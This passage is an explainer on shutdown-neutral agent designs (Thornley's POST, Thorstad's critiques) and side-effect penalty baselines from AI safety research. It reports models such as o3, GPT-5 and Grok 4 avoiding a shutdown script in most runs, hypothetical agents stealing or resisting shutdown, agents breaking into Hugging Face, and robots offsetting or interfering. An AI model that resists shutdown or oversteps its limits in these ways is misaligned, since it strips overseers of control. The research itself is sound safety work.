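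All of these are small models choosing between written options. The results show that the method can change such choices, but they provide little evidence about an agent that works for days and has real ways to stop people from shutting it down.

### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so the user expects $100 from honesty and $3 from theft. But for any given shutdown time, stealing leaves the user $1 richer, so a neutral agent that cares only about the user's bank balance steals.

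Thornley replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a good answer when people can recover from the first mistake.

Thorstad objects more generally that POST agents lose performance. In one of the gridworlds, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button for extra time and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while a POST agent that chooses at random averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the POST agent would average 51, and the loss grows without limit as that coin's value rises.

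Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length. The random choice itself matters less in deployment, where run lengths are uncertain. The loss then takes other forms, such as the half point in the speech example or the $97 in the theft example.

The protection against resistance also has a gap. Suppose an agent that allows shutdown expects to make 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. If it resists, it expects to make 0 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, because surviving after resisting would be a sign that it is powerful enough to make many paperclips. Neither option is better at both times, so Neutrality doesn't decide between them, and Neutrality+ favours resisting by a total of 10 to 4. Nobody has built a neutral agent yet, but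 Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because the agent would use as few resources as possible to resist and none to hide it.

Thornley designed POST for cases where the rest of the agent's objective is wrong. A neutral agent that wrongly values paperclips above everything still has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. The design therefore tolerates errors in the agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length, but not a failure to make the agent neutral. Thornley argues that neutrality is easier to train than good values, because the rule is simple and a trajectory's length is easy to observe. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

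### Whether the problem is as hard as it looks

Accepting this drawback may be unnecessary if ordinary agents would stop when it mattered. Thorstad asks a narrower question: if an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, would it be hard to make the agent stop on request? He gives the example of his dog, which eats things it shouldn't on walks when given the choice, but drops them when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop, and it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. An agent that respects people's wishes might well care about tampering once someone has asked it to stop.

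An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose a robot gives a 1% probability to its work ending in a disaster worth −1,000, and otherwise expects a gain of 20. Continuing is worth about 9.8, so it carries on. If the request raises the probability of disaster to 5%, continuing is worth −31, and the robot has reason to stop. The request has this effect only if the robot counts the disaster as bad and trusts the person asking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate that an agent may understand what people want without acting on it.

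Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most forceful instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

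Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear requests, which seems a fair reading for most of these models. He also notes that the study used a single task in which nothing serious could go wrong, and this limits the reassuring results as much as the worrying ones. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test, which could at least widen the range of tasks. Thorstad shows that the existing arguments don't establish that the problem is hard, but a designer who skips the precaution is relying on training to produce respect for urgent requests.

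### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also keep the agent's task as it is and subtract a penalty from its reward for whatever else the agent changes. The designer has to choose a baseline for measuring those changes. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines, including the starting state and the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent has to predict the second state because it depends on a history that never happened.

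Two situations on a conveyor belt show how the baselines differ. For simplicity, suppose the penalty is 10 for each object whose condition at the end differs from the baseline.

In the first, a dish of sushi is moving towards a diner. The dish was full at the start, so under the starting-state baseline the robot loses 10 if the diner eats the sushi. The robot therefore has reason to take the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Under the inaction baseline there is no penalty, because the diner would have eaten the sushi even if the robot had done nothing.

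In the second, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the robot gets a reward of 15 for lifting it off. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a side effect. The robot does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

A third baseline, recomputed at every step, is what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gets a penalty for putting it back.

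| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the diner | Rescues it |
| No action since the start | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then lets it break |
| No action from this step on | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

Resetting the baseline can also discourage repairs. If the robot has left a tap running, the baseline soon includes a flooded room, so turning off the tap counts as a change. The designer could penalize the robot for the coming flood when it opens the tap, but the robot would still have no reason to turn the tap off later.

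The choice of baseline also affects shutdown. The lamp robot is on at the start, so if being switched off counts as a change, the starting-state baseline gives it a new reason to resist. The inaction baseline avoids this if the designer would have pressed the switch even if the robot had done nothing. But designers often press the switch because of something the robot has done. In that case, a robot that had done nothing since the start would still be on, so being off counts as a side effect and the robot again has reason to resist. The third baseline avoids this problem, because once the designer is reaching for the switch, doing nothing leads to shutdown.

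Even with a suitable baseline, the designer has to set the size of the penalty. Suppose making coffee is worth 5 and always dirties one cup, and a shortcut that breaks a vase saves time worth 2. The robot breaks the vase if the penalty per object is below 2, and makes no coffee if it is above 5. The designer also has to decide which changes count, and the robot has to correctly predict what would happen if it did nothing. If it wrongly expects the vase to break anyway, it can break the vase without expecting a penalty.

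Side-effect penalties can limit the damage from a bad task reward, but a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. A truly neutral agent, by contrast, wouldn't give anything up for more time, however much it stood to gain. With both designs, it is also uncertain what the agent will learn in training. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small gridworlds, and an agent that learns to leave vases alone there may not learn to avoid other side effects.
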